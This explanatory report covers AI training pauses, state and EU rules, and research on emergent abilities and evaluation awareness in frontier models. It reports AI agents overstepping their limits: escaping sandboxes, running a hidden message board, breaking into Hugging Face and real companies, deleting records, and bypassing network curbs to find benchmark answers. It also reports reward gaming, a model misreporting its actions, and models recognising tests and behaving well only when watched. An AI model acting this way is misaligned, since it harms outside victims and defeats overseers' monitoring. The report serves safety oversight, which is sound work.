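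SB 53 can nevertheless make a company's promise to test during training legally binding. If its framework called for a test at every fourfold increase in compute, skipping one would break the law and could lead to a civil penalty. Anthropic had such a rule when SB 53 took effect but dropped it the following month. A company that changes its framework only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gives companies some incentive to promise less, since they can be penalised only for breaking their own promises.

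A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never see them.

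Other states have followed California, including Illinois with SB 315 and New York with the RAISE Act. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its safety duties begin on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it emphasizes disclosure, requiring large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

### Voluntary promises

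The Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain the clearest promise to assess models during training, but no court can enforce it. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The words "as appropriate" leave the timing to each company. The companies also promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves.

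Six companies signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. If a company had promised to run certain tests, an auditor could check whether it had run them.

### One developer on day 50

A hypothetical American company with $2 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU Code and both voluntary agreements. It is training a model that it plans to sell in Europe. The run will take 100 days at constant speed and use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the company finished its compute estimate on the day the run began. The model passed the EU threshold on day 4 and the Californian one on day 34. It is now 1 December 2026, day 50, and nobody outside the training team has used the model.

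| Rule | What the company owes by day 50 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission, due by day 14. On the Commission's reading, also continuous risk assessment and security |
| EU Code of Practice | A framework, due within four weeks of the notice; any lighter tests whose trigger points have passed; security for the weights; a judgment that the risks are acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, and whatever that framework promises to do during training |
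| New York's RAISE Act | No safety duties until 1 January 2027, which is day 81 |
| Seoul commitments | Risk assessment during training "as appropriate" |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audit, with no set date for testing the model |

If the company's framework sets its first trigger point at the end of pretraining, it may not have run any dangerous-capability tests by day 50. It could still argue that it had complied with everything in the table. Neither the EU's rules nor California's limit how much a model can grow between tests, require a developer to pause training while it waits for a result, or require outsiders to test an unfinished model before anyone uses it.

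If staff start using a saved copy of the model widely on day 51, California's rules on internal use become relevant, and the company should follow the review process in its framework before giving them that access. It also becomes much harder to argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't yet apply. But if the company keeps the model inside the training team until day 100, neither change happens, even though the model may be far more capable by then.

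If thieves copy the half-trained weights on day 60, the Code requires the company to report the breach to the AI Office within five days of finding out. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage, so Californian officials might not hear about it until somebody had used the stolen model to do harm.

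## What happened when developers paused or held back training?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed training several times in 2026, usually by choice and usually after something had gone wrong. A company's published policy clearly required this only once, in August, when OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February, during the RL run for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the model these habits, and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the habits appeared (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

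By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments (the tasks, tools and graders a model trains with) faster than it could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, a mistake OpenAI's RL guidelines also aim to prevent. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments and fixed them before reinstating them. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

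To see how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. The same model behaved better before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This supports the decision to spend a month on repairs, although the evidence is limited because another AI model simulated the outcome of every action.

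### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June, OpenAI began RL runs for several research models it did not plan to release. In many of the training environments, the agents had no permission to contact each other or use the internet, but they found ways to do both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note on their improvised message board to 12 May and their first internet access to 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but when the agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the board. Engineers rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

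Most of the activity described below came from one model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. It was taking a test named ExploitGym, in which agents attack software to retrieve a hidden answer. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

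Most of them already had the hidden answer by then, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores. OpenAI had already seen similar persistence in the long-horizon model whose internal use it had paused. According to OpenAI, that model looked for ways to act outside its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped and reported back to the user.

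A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, 54 days after they first reached the internet. The break-in happened during a dangerous-capability evaluation, so the testing created the danger. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to see what it could do, as good elicitation requires.

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible. It also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, and reviewed each job individually before letting it resume. It paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI acknowledged in September that this did not stop all research.

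During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its training environments, attacked them itself to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. The case for restarting therefore depended mainly on better containment and less on evidence that the models now behaved well.

Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The new monitoring is an ongoing expense. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20 units of computation for every 100 that the monitored models use.

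The lost training time may have been worth more. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for Astra's training run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving that many idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work during the pause.

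### The hold on OpenAI's largest run

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its internal evaluations could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

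OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model was Critical. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and it began moving work on Astra into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research. Many Astra jobs were still on hold on 18 August, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

The company also held back its largest planned RL run, which was for a future version of Astra. In the meantime, it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to study how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

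While the run was on hold, testers worked out which level Astra had reached. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test and found two previously unreported flaws while doing it. In expert-led tests, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level.

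OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. The hold had lasted longer than the two-week pause but probably no more than 40 days, the time between the 19 July alert and the restart. OpenAI said it restarted the run because new safety and security requirements were in place.

*Path to Astra* also reports encouraging results on alignment. OpenAI added bait to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, so that a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests OpenAI ran, because even if a model never took the bait in 100 tests, its true rate could be about 3%. The results are also for the version of Astra that was about to go on sale, not the successor that the restarted run was meant to produce.

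OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the restart. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of that month. OpenAI says the safeguards delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it did not say by how much.

### Anthropic's summer pauses

OpenAI's disclosure of its agents' behaviour prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own cyber evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. An outside partner had built all the tests and mistakenly left internet access open, while telling Claude it had none.

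Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. In August the UK's AISI reported another case from its own tests of Mythos 5.

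Anthropic stopped all outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Before restarting the evaluations, it built a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It asked partners to cut off internet access by default, confirm that every task is solvable, and have the model try to escape under supervision before testing begins. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, though some environments were still awaiting human review.

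A developer that stops dangerous-capability evaluations can no longer track what its models can do. Anthropic paused only part of its RL training, so its unreleased models could keep improving while outsiders were not testing their hacking ability. A developer that follows the graded approach should stop making its models more capable until it can test them safely.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its search had missed. In January, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during an evaluation, but nobody noticed this warning until August. The company also admitted that its pre-release checks had found no sign of misalignment this severe in any of the models.

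Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident to test whether newer models were safer. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the original incident because it accepted Mythos 5's insistence that its surroundings were simulated.

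### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run was looking for information about the writer of a blog post. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed which public benchmark the task came from and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files. It then got past the network restrictions and tested the connection by asking an outside chatbot for the capital of France. It went on to send the chatbot 18 more questions, most of which included clues from the task.

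Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The monitors raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under OpenAI's August rules, teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, the response took about five times as long as the rules allowed, though it was far quicker than in July.

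OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. That decision seems right, because the penalty had evidently not prevented it.

To decide when to restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI made repairs and tightened its network restrictions. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially use without its monitors detecting them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier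 AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, but OpenAI's own report gives 20 September, which fits the 11-day pause.

This is the best-supported restart of the year, because OpenAI tested the repaired environments by attacking them and described what it found. But only OpenAI ran the tests and judged whether the results were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. If those existed on 1 October, OpenAI resumed training with weaknesses that its own agents had missed.

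### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using external tools when that might be unsafe.

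Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra came from the run that restarted on 28 August. If it did, the improved security around that run did not produce a better-behaved model.

OpenAI hoped to keep the base model and give it more RL training to avoid repeating the expensive pretraining. By November it had published test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the decision set the company back one version and a month or two. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. A developer that tests each version should expect to reject some, but OpenAI did not say what results would require it to reject a model.

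### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training began, and it needed time to protect the weights against theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

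Anthropic is using the delay to build highly restricted computing clusters and replace outside software with its own. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. More than 100 employees are joining the dozens who had already moved to safety and security work. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that smaller research projects continue and that Amodei promised a longer delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another while tests continued.

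Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. The company had also mentioned the delay as a risk to investors in its stock market prospectus a month earlier. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's researchers inside Anthropic might also be able to see when the run begins. The stronger objection is that Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory progress and has published no test that the work must pass.

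Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Investors did not seem to mind, since the shares rose about 7% that morning, though index funds were also due to buy them that day. The hold on Mythos from February to June probably took away more of the developer's lead. Amodei wrote in October that it had likely used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

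### Which warnings came from tests?

| Case in 2026 | First warning | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Odd habits noticed during an RL run | Undid three days of training |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty environments, and accidental training on reasoning | Froze changes to environments for about a month |
| OpenAI, July | Security alert after a break-in | Paused RL training of its latest models for two weeks |
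| OpenAI, August | Capability tests of Astra, soon after the break-in | Held its largest RL run for up to about 40 days |
| Anthropic, July and August | Search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure | Paused cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL for up to several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Monitoring alert after an agent got out | Paused its most capable models for 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | Alignment tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled the release |
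| Anthropic, November | None; the company raised its standards | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

Planned tests gave the first warning about Astra in August and GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but only the August warning led the developer to hold back training. The three pauses after break-ins or escapes were reactions to accidents. The February rollback shows that checkpoints are useful when staff watch a run closely, but no capability level triggered it. Anthropic's delay to pretraining resembles a gate, but the company has published no conditions for it.

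The August hold comes closest to what advocates of graded testing proposed. OpenAI tested a model before release, got a worrying result, slowed down, and learned what it could from smaller runs before starting a larger one. Hillebrandt's 2023 schedule followed the same logic.

But the warning came late, with little or no safety buffer. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and 25 days later it had concluded that Astra was. Some training continued in between, so Astra may have reached the Critical threshold during August.

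It is also hard to know what the tests would have achieved alone, because OpenAI was already rebuilding its defences in response to the break-in. When the large run resumed, the company did not publish a limit on how far training could go before the next full test.

A halt at the Critical level would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical by then, and the model behind the break-in was about the size of one the company already sold. To catch the danger in time, OpenAI would have had to test whether its agents stayed within their limits when given an impossible task, and to act on what one of its teams had seen in May.

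## Does passing at one level say anything about the next?

A test result describes one checkpoint. A developer who continues training because of a pass assumes that the next checkpoint will be only a little more capable and will behave as well as the last. Research supports the assumption about capability for some abilities but not for others. The assumption about behaviour has less support, because a more capable model may pass the same test for a different reason.

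### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute to show the same rise.

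Another of their examples shows how a failed test can mislead. Even the largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same basic design, with about eight times as much compute, and it did better than guessing.

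*AI governance challenges part 1*, by the European think tank CFG, concludes from cases like these that nobody can safely infer from one model's abilities what the next, larger version will be able to do. It therefore considers rules based on capability tests, such as Anthropic's, insufficient on their own.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, the problem that Hillebrandt also pointed out. If every step of a task has to be right, the chance of success is roughly:

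success on the whole task = (success per step)^(number of steps)

Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, and a developer tests a model five times during training. The model's success rate on each step rises by ten percentage points between tests, and the model attempts the whole attack 20 times in each test.

| Test | Success per step | Success on the whole attack | Expected successes in 20 attempts |
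|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% | 7.0 |

The testers have about a 49% chance of seeing no successes in the first three rounds. They might then see two in the fourth and seven in the fifth, and conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. The jump became a smooth curve when they gave partial credit for correct digits, and tests with many more questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. On the BIG-Bench language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer.

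The jump still matters because a real attack also fails if one step fails, so the model in the example does become much more dangerous between the third test and the fifth. The research suggests that testers could predict the jump better by scoring each step separately. They would have recorded 50%, 60% and 70% on the first three tests, and could have predicted the next two results quite well. In practice, the steps would differ in difficulty and depend on one another, so the forecast would be rougher.

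Better scoring methods do not remove every jump in performance. Wei and colleagues had already noted that some jumps appear on tasks where each answer is a single choice, so there are no steps whose success rates multiply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined checkpoints on two exam-style benchmarks and found that performance improved only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The same threshold appeared with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

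Whether a model gains a skill may also depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. When they tested whether the skill extended to numbers of other lengths, the models fell into two clusters, even with a continuous score. If frontier models learn some skills this way, a developer that restarts a run can't assume that the model will gain the same skills at the same point.

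### How well can developers predict the next level?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. They did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or rose suddenly in a way that would have been hard to extrapolate.

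Small changes to an experiment could also alter the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a quiz about everyday knowledge, one research group's models improved smoothly while another's went up and down. The groups had trained on some of the same data, but their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues also found that a real trend can disappear if the models compared are too similar in loss. This is a problem for graded testing, because models separated by short steps have similar losses.

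Prediction works better when the pretraining data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. A developer can roughly meet the same-data condition within one run if it doesn't change the data mix partway through. Companies that compare log-perplexity with each other cannot meet it, because they train on different data.

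The most encouraging forecast comes from *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). Its method measures how well a model predicts each next token of an expert's worked solution. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps, so this measure improves before the test score does.

They tried this on OLMo 3, an open model series whose developer publishes checkpoints from every stage of training. They calculated 80 variants of the measure and chose among them using only early checkpoints. They then used checkpoints up to step 80,000 to predict scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 from compute.

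An 18-fold increase is much larger than the old testing intervals of 2×, 4× and 6×, so in principle a developer could use such a forecast to decide where to put its tests. But the errors were uneven, and on one benchmark the method was off by 6.9 points while a simple curve based on compute was almost exactly right. The forecasts also come from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and Patel and colleagues did not test any agentic tasks, such as hacking a network.

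Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports frequent reversals, even late in training. Testers can smooth out some of this noise by averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), this made forecasts more accurate on 20 of 30 tasks. Averaging is practical for automated tests, but few developers would repeat a two-week expert trial on three almost identical models.

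In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted agents' benchmark scores from models' release dates. They used the date to estimate a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons judged by people, then used the rating to estimate its benchmark score. In February 2025 they forecast that by early 2026, general-purpose agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, and state-of-the-art agents would solve 87%. The 33-point gap suggests how much a forecast depends on the effort put into the agent. Forecasting from dates also assumes that progress continues at its past pace, which is doubtful if AI is now accelerating research.

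Small steps probably bring small changes in most abilities that a developer measures continuously. They protect less against abilities that nobody measures, that develop quickly, as in-context learning did, or that come as a surprise, as the mathematical skill of OpenAI's models did.

### Why earlier passes might not count

Even if developers could perfectly predict a more capable model's abilities, they would still need to know whether it would use them safely. Good behaviour at lower levels may reveal little about that.

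A test of behaviour is useful only if the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere. A weak model can't reliably recognise a test or get around one, so it can't behave well only when it is being watched. A stronger model can. It may pass because it is well behaved or because it has recognised the test, and the result looks the same either way. On this argument, the two models differ in kind, and no number of passes by the weak one is evidence about how the strong one will behave.

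A model can pass at one capability level and still fail at the next, even if it has no secret plan. Training shapes what a model does in the situations it meets. A model too weak to copy its own weights to another computer never faces a real choice about whether to do so, so training hasn't shaped what it would do once it could, and testing hasn't shown it. This is a version of the concern, raised on Arbital, about the gap between training and later conditions.

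Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its training method produces models that misbehave whenever they believe nobody is watching. A weak model that never forms such a belief will pass every test whether or not the method has this flaw, so after 50 passes the developer should still put the chance at 20%. A very strong model that recognises every test will also pass in both cases, so its results shouldn't change the estimate either.

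Suppose an intermediate model recognises only half the tests as tests. If the training method is bad, the model will misbehave in the other half and the developer will notice. Such a model has about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of passing five independent tests, so five passes should lower the developer's estimate that the method is bad from 20% to below 1%. Intermediate models are therefore the most informative ones to test, which is a good reason to test at several levels instead of only at the end.

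The calculation assumes that tests are independent, but real tests share styles and scenarios, so a model that recognises one may recognise all similar ones. The developer also has to know roughly how often the model recognises tests to tell whether its results are still informative.

### Evaluation awareness during training

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can increase during training even if nobody trains for it. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a clear case in September 2025, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined further in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). During part of the RL training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The RL tasks were meant to improve the model's abilities and included no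 alignment tests.

The model never made this remark on capability tests. But on both kinds of test, it increasingly reasoned about how somebody might grade or monitor its work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this reasoning metagaming. In one scenario, the model considered whether a hidden evaluation would compare its private answers with the ones it gave a safety board. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in tests where reasoning length hardly changed.

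Such reasoning doesn't always change what a model does. In the safety-board scenario, o3 misbehaved about as often at the end of this training as at the start. In the finished o3, however, awareness of being in an alignment test affected how often it misbehaved. A model could also deliberately underperform on capability tests, which would make it look further from a dangerous level than it is.

Outsiders can trace evaluation awareness in OLMo 3 from one training stage to the next. The LessWrong post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* describes an experiment in which researchers gave checkpoints the same 444 harmful or adversarial requests, eight times each. Another AI model then judged whether the written reasoning mentioned that the request might be a test.

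| Training stage | Reasoning that mentions a possible test |
|---|---|
| End of pretraining | About 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Much higher |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | Falls sharply |
| RL training | Rises about 1.5-fold on average from start to end |

OLMo probably learned some of this habit by imitation, since another model had written the example answers and 21% of a sample of them mentioned a possible test. The sharp fall is harder to explain, because the better answers in each pair mentioned tests more often than the worse ones (8% versus 1.6%). The rise during RL is the most relevant change for frontier models, which get a lot of RL training, although OLMo's training differs from theirs in other ways.

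The post cites earlier research by Goodfire and the UK's AISI that gives a rough idea of how much this distorts the results. Open models mentioned a possible test in about 3% to 6% of answers, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers. At the top of both ranges, awareness would raise a model's overall refusal rate by about one percentage point (6% of 18). The true effect may be smaller, since the requests that look most like tests are also the ones models tend to refuse anyway. But if a model came to suspect a test every time, the distortion could reach the full 18 points. These figures also exclude any awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

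### Harder reasoning to read

Testers learned about o3's awareness by reading its reasoning, and this may become harder. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that during RL the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be monitoring or grading it. Finding these terms took extensive manual review, and a monitor searching for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed them.

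A model may also stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, o3 engaged in metagaming in 54.9% of samples late in its RL training, and falsified the log or otherwise misbehaved in 95.2%. By the time OpenAI deployed the model, after alignment training, these figures had fallen to 2.7% and 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to reason about the grader without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell the two apart.

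The worrying explanation is at least possible. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to behave differently in tests. Some of the difference remained after they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning.

Pachocki expects these problems to grow as log-perplexity falls further, with alignment audits becoming less reliable and models becoming more aware of both tests and training. The monitoring milestone in his proposal could therefore be a successor to reading the model's written reasoning. He has access to unpublished results, but his post gives no measurements to support the forecast.

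### What can make the next test more informative?

The simplest response is to test at shorter steps. If a model has changed only slightly since the last test, its behaviour is less likely to have changed much. This is plausible but far from guaranteed, since even GPT-6.1 Astra, a minor update, behaved worse than its predecessor. Tests caught that change, but shorter steps help much less with changes that tests cannot detect. Once a model recognises the whole set of tests, it will keep passing them however often the developer runs them.

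Developers can also look for trends across checkpoints. A single test of o3 that found awareness of being tested in 20.6% of cases would have been hard to interpret, but the rise from 2% showed that RL was making alignment tests less reliable. A developer could decide in advance that a pass no longer counts as evidence of good behaviour once awareness exceeds, say, 10%. Past that point, it would have to build more realistic tests or pause training. OpenAI's RL guidelines recommend something similar.

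Trends can reverse, though. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of a small OLMo 3 model on 76 tasks. The tasks check for reasoning that would help an AI pursue almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour.

| Checkpoint | Answers with such reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 25.0% | 16% to 36% |
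| After training on pairs of answers | 38.2% | 28% to 49% |
| RL step 175 | 34.2% | 24% to 45% |
| RL step 200 | 46.1% | 34% to 58% |
| RL step 800 | 22.4% | 13% to 32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5% to 20% |

A developer that looked only at the first and last checkpoints would have missed the rise in between. Stopping at step 200, however, might have meant abandoning a run that would have ended with a better score. The jump just before step 200 is probably partly noise, since it amounts to only nine of the 76 tasks. The height of the peak is also uncertain, because the two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at that step. The later fall is better supported, because it continued over several checkpoints and the judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers.

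Even the fall in worrying answers is hard to interpret. In the LessWrong post's experiment, mentions of testing fell after training on pairs of answers and rose during RL. In this experiment, worrying answers rose after training on pairs and ended lower after RL. The experiments used different tests and partly different models, so this may be coincidence, but the pattern is roughly what we would expect if a model gave safer answers when it suspected a test. A rising rate of bad behaviour is therefore a fairly clear warning, but a falling rate is reassuring only if evaluation awareness isn't rising at the same time.

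Evidence from inside a model could help detect when it recognizes a test but doesn't say so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes, simple calculations that detect a particular pattern in a network's internal activity. They tested whether the probes could tell honesty-test prompts from ordinary conversation prompts in six open models. Given one of each, the best probe for each model identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In OLMo 3, the pattern was already present after pretraining and became clearer with fine-tuning.

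At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested, so the probes found something that reading the text would miss. But they may have detected differences in topic and style between test questions and everyday chat, rather than a belief about being tested. The probes' results hardly matched what the models wrote on individual prompts, and at some layers of the OLMo networks the probes did worse than guessing.

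In three of the four models with reported results, Heidari and colleagues also strengthened the pattern artificially, and the models then mentioned tests more often. This suggests the pattern is related to awareness. For safety testing, a developer would instead want to suppress the pattern and check whether the model still behaves well. Weakening it did not consistently reduce mentions of testing, though there were few to begin with. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that training a model to satisfy a probe may teach it to avoid detection instead. A developer that wants to rely on probes should therefore keep them out of training and use them only to check the result.

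## Could the industry agree on limits to capability or its rate of growth?

If tests reveal less about models as they improve, a developer may have to stop at some capability level until researchers have better tests. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, so in 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for limits that would apply to all of them. The idea now has wide industry support, but nobody has proposed both a specific first limit and a usable test for moving past it.

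### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI set out its proposal in two posts in November 2026. One contains Pachocki's proposal that developers stop at a shared limit, based partly on log-perplexity, until monitoring reaches a milestone. In his post for OpenAI, he says he wants this soon because he thinks AI could produce a burst of improvements to pretraining as early as 2027, as it recently did with mathematical results, and he doubts that AI will speed up alignment and monitoring enough to keep pace. A limit on the model's score would still apply if AI did most of the research.

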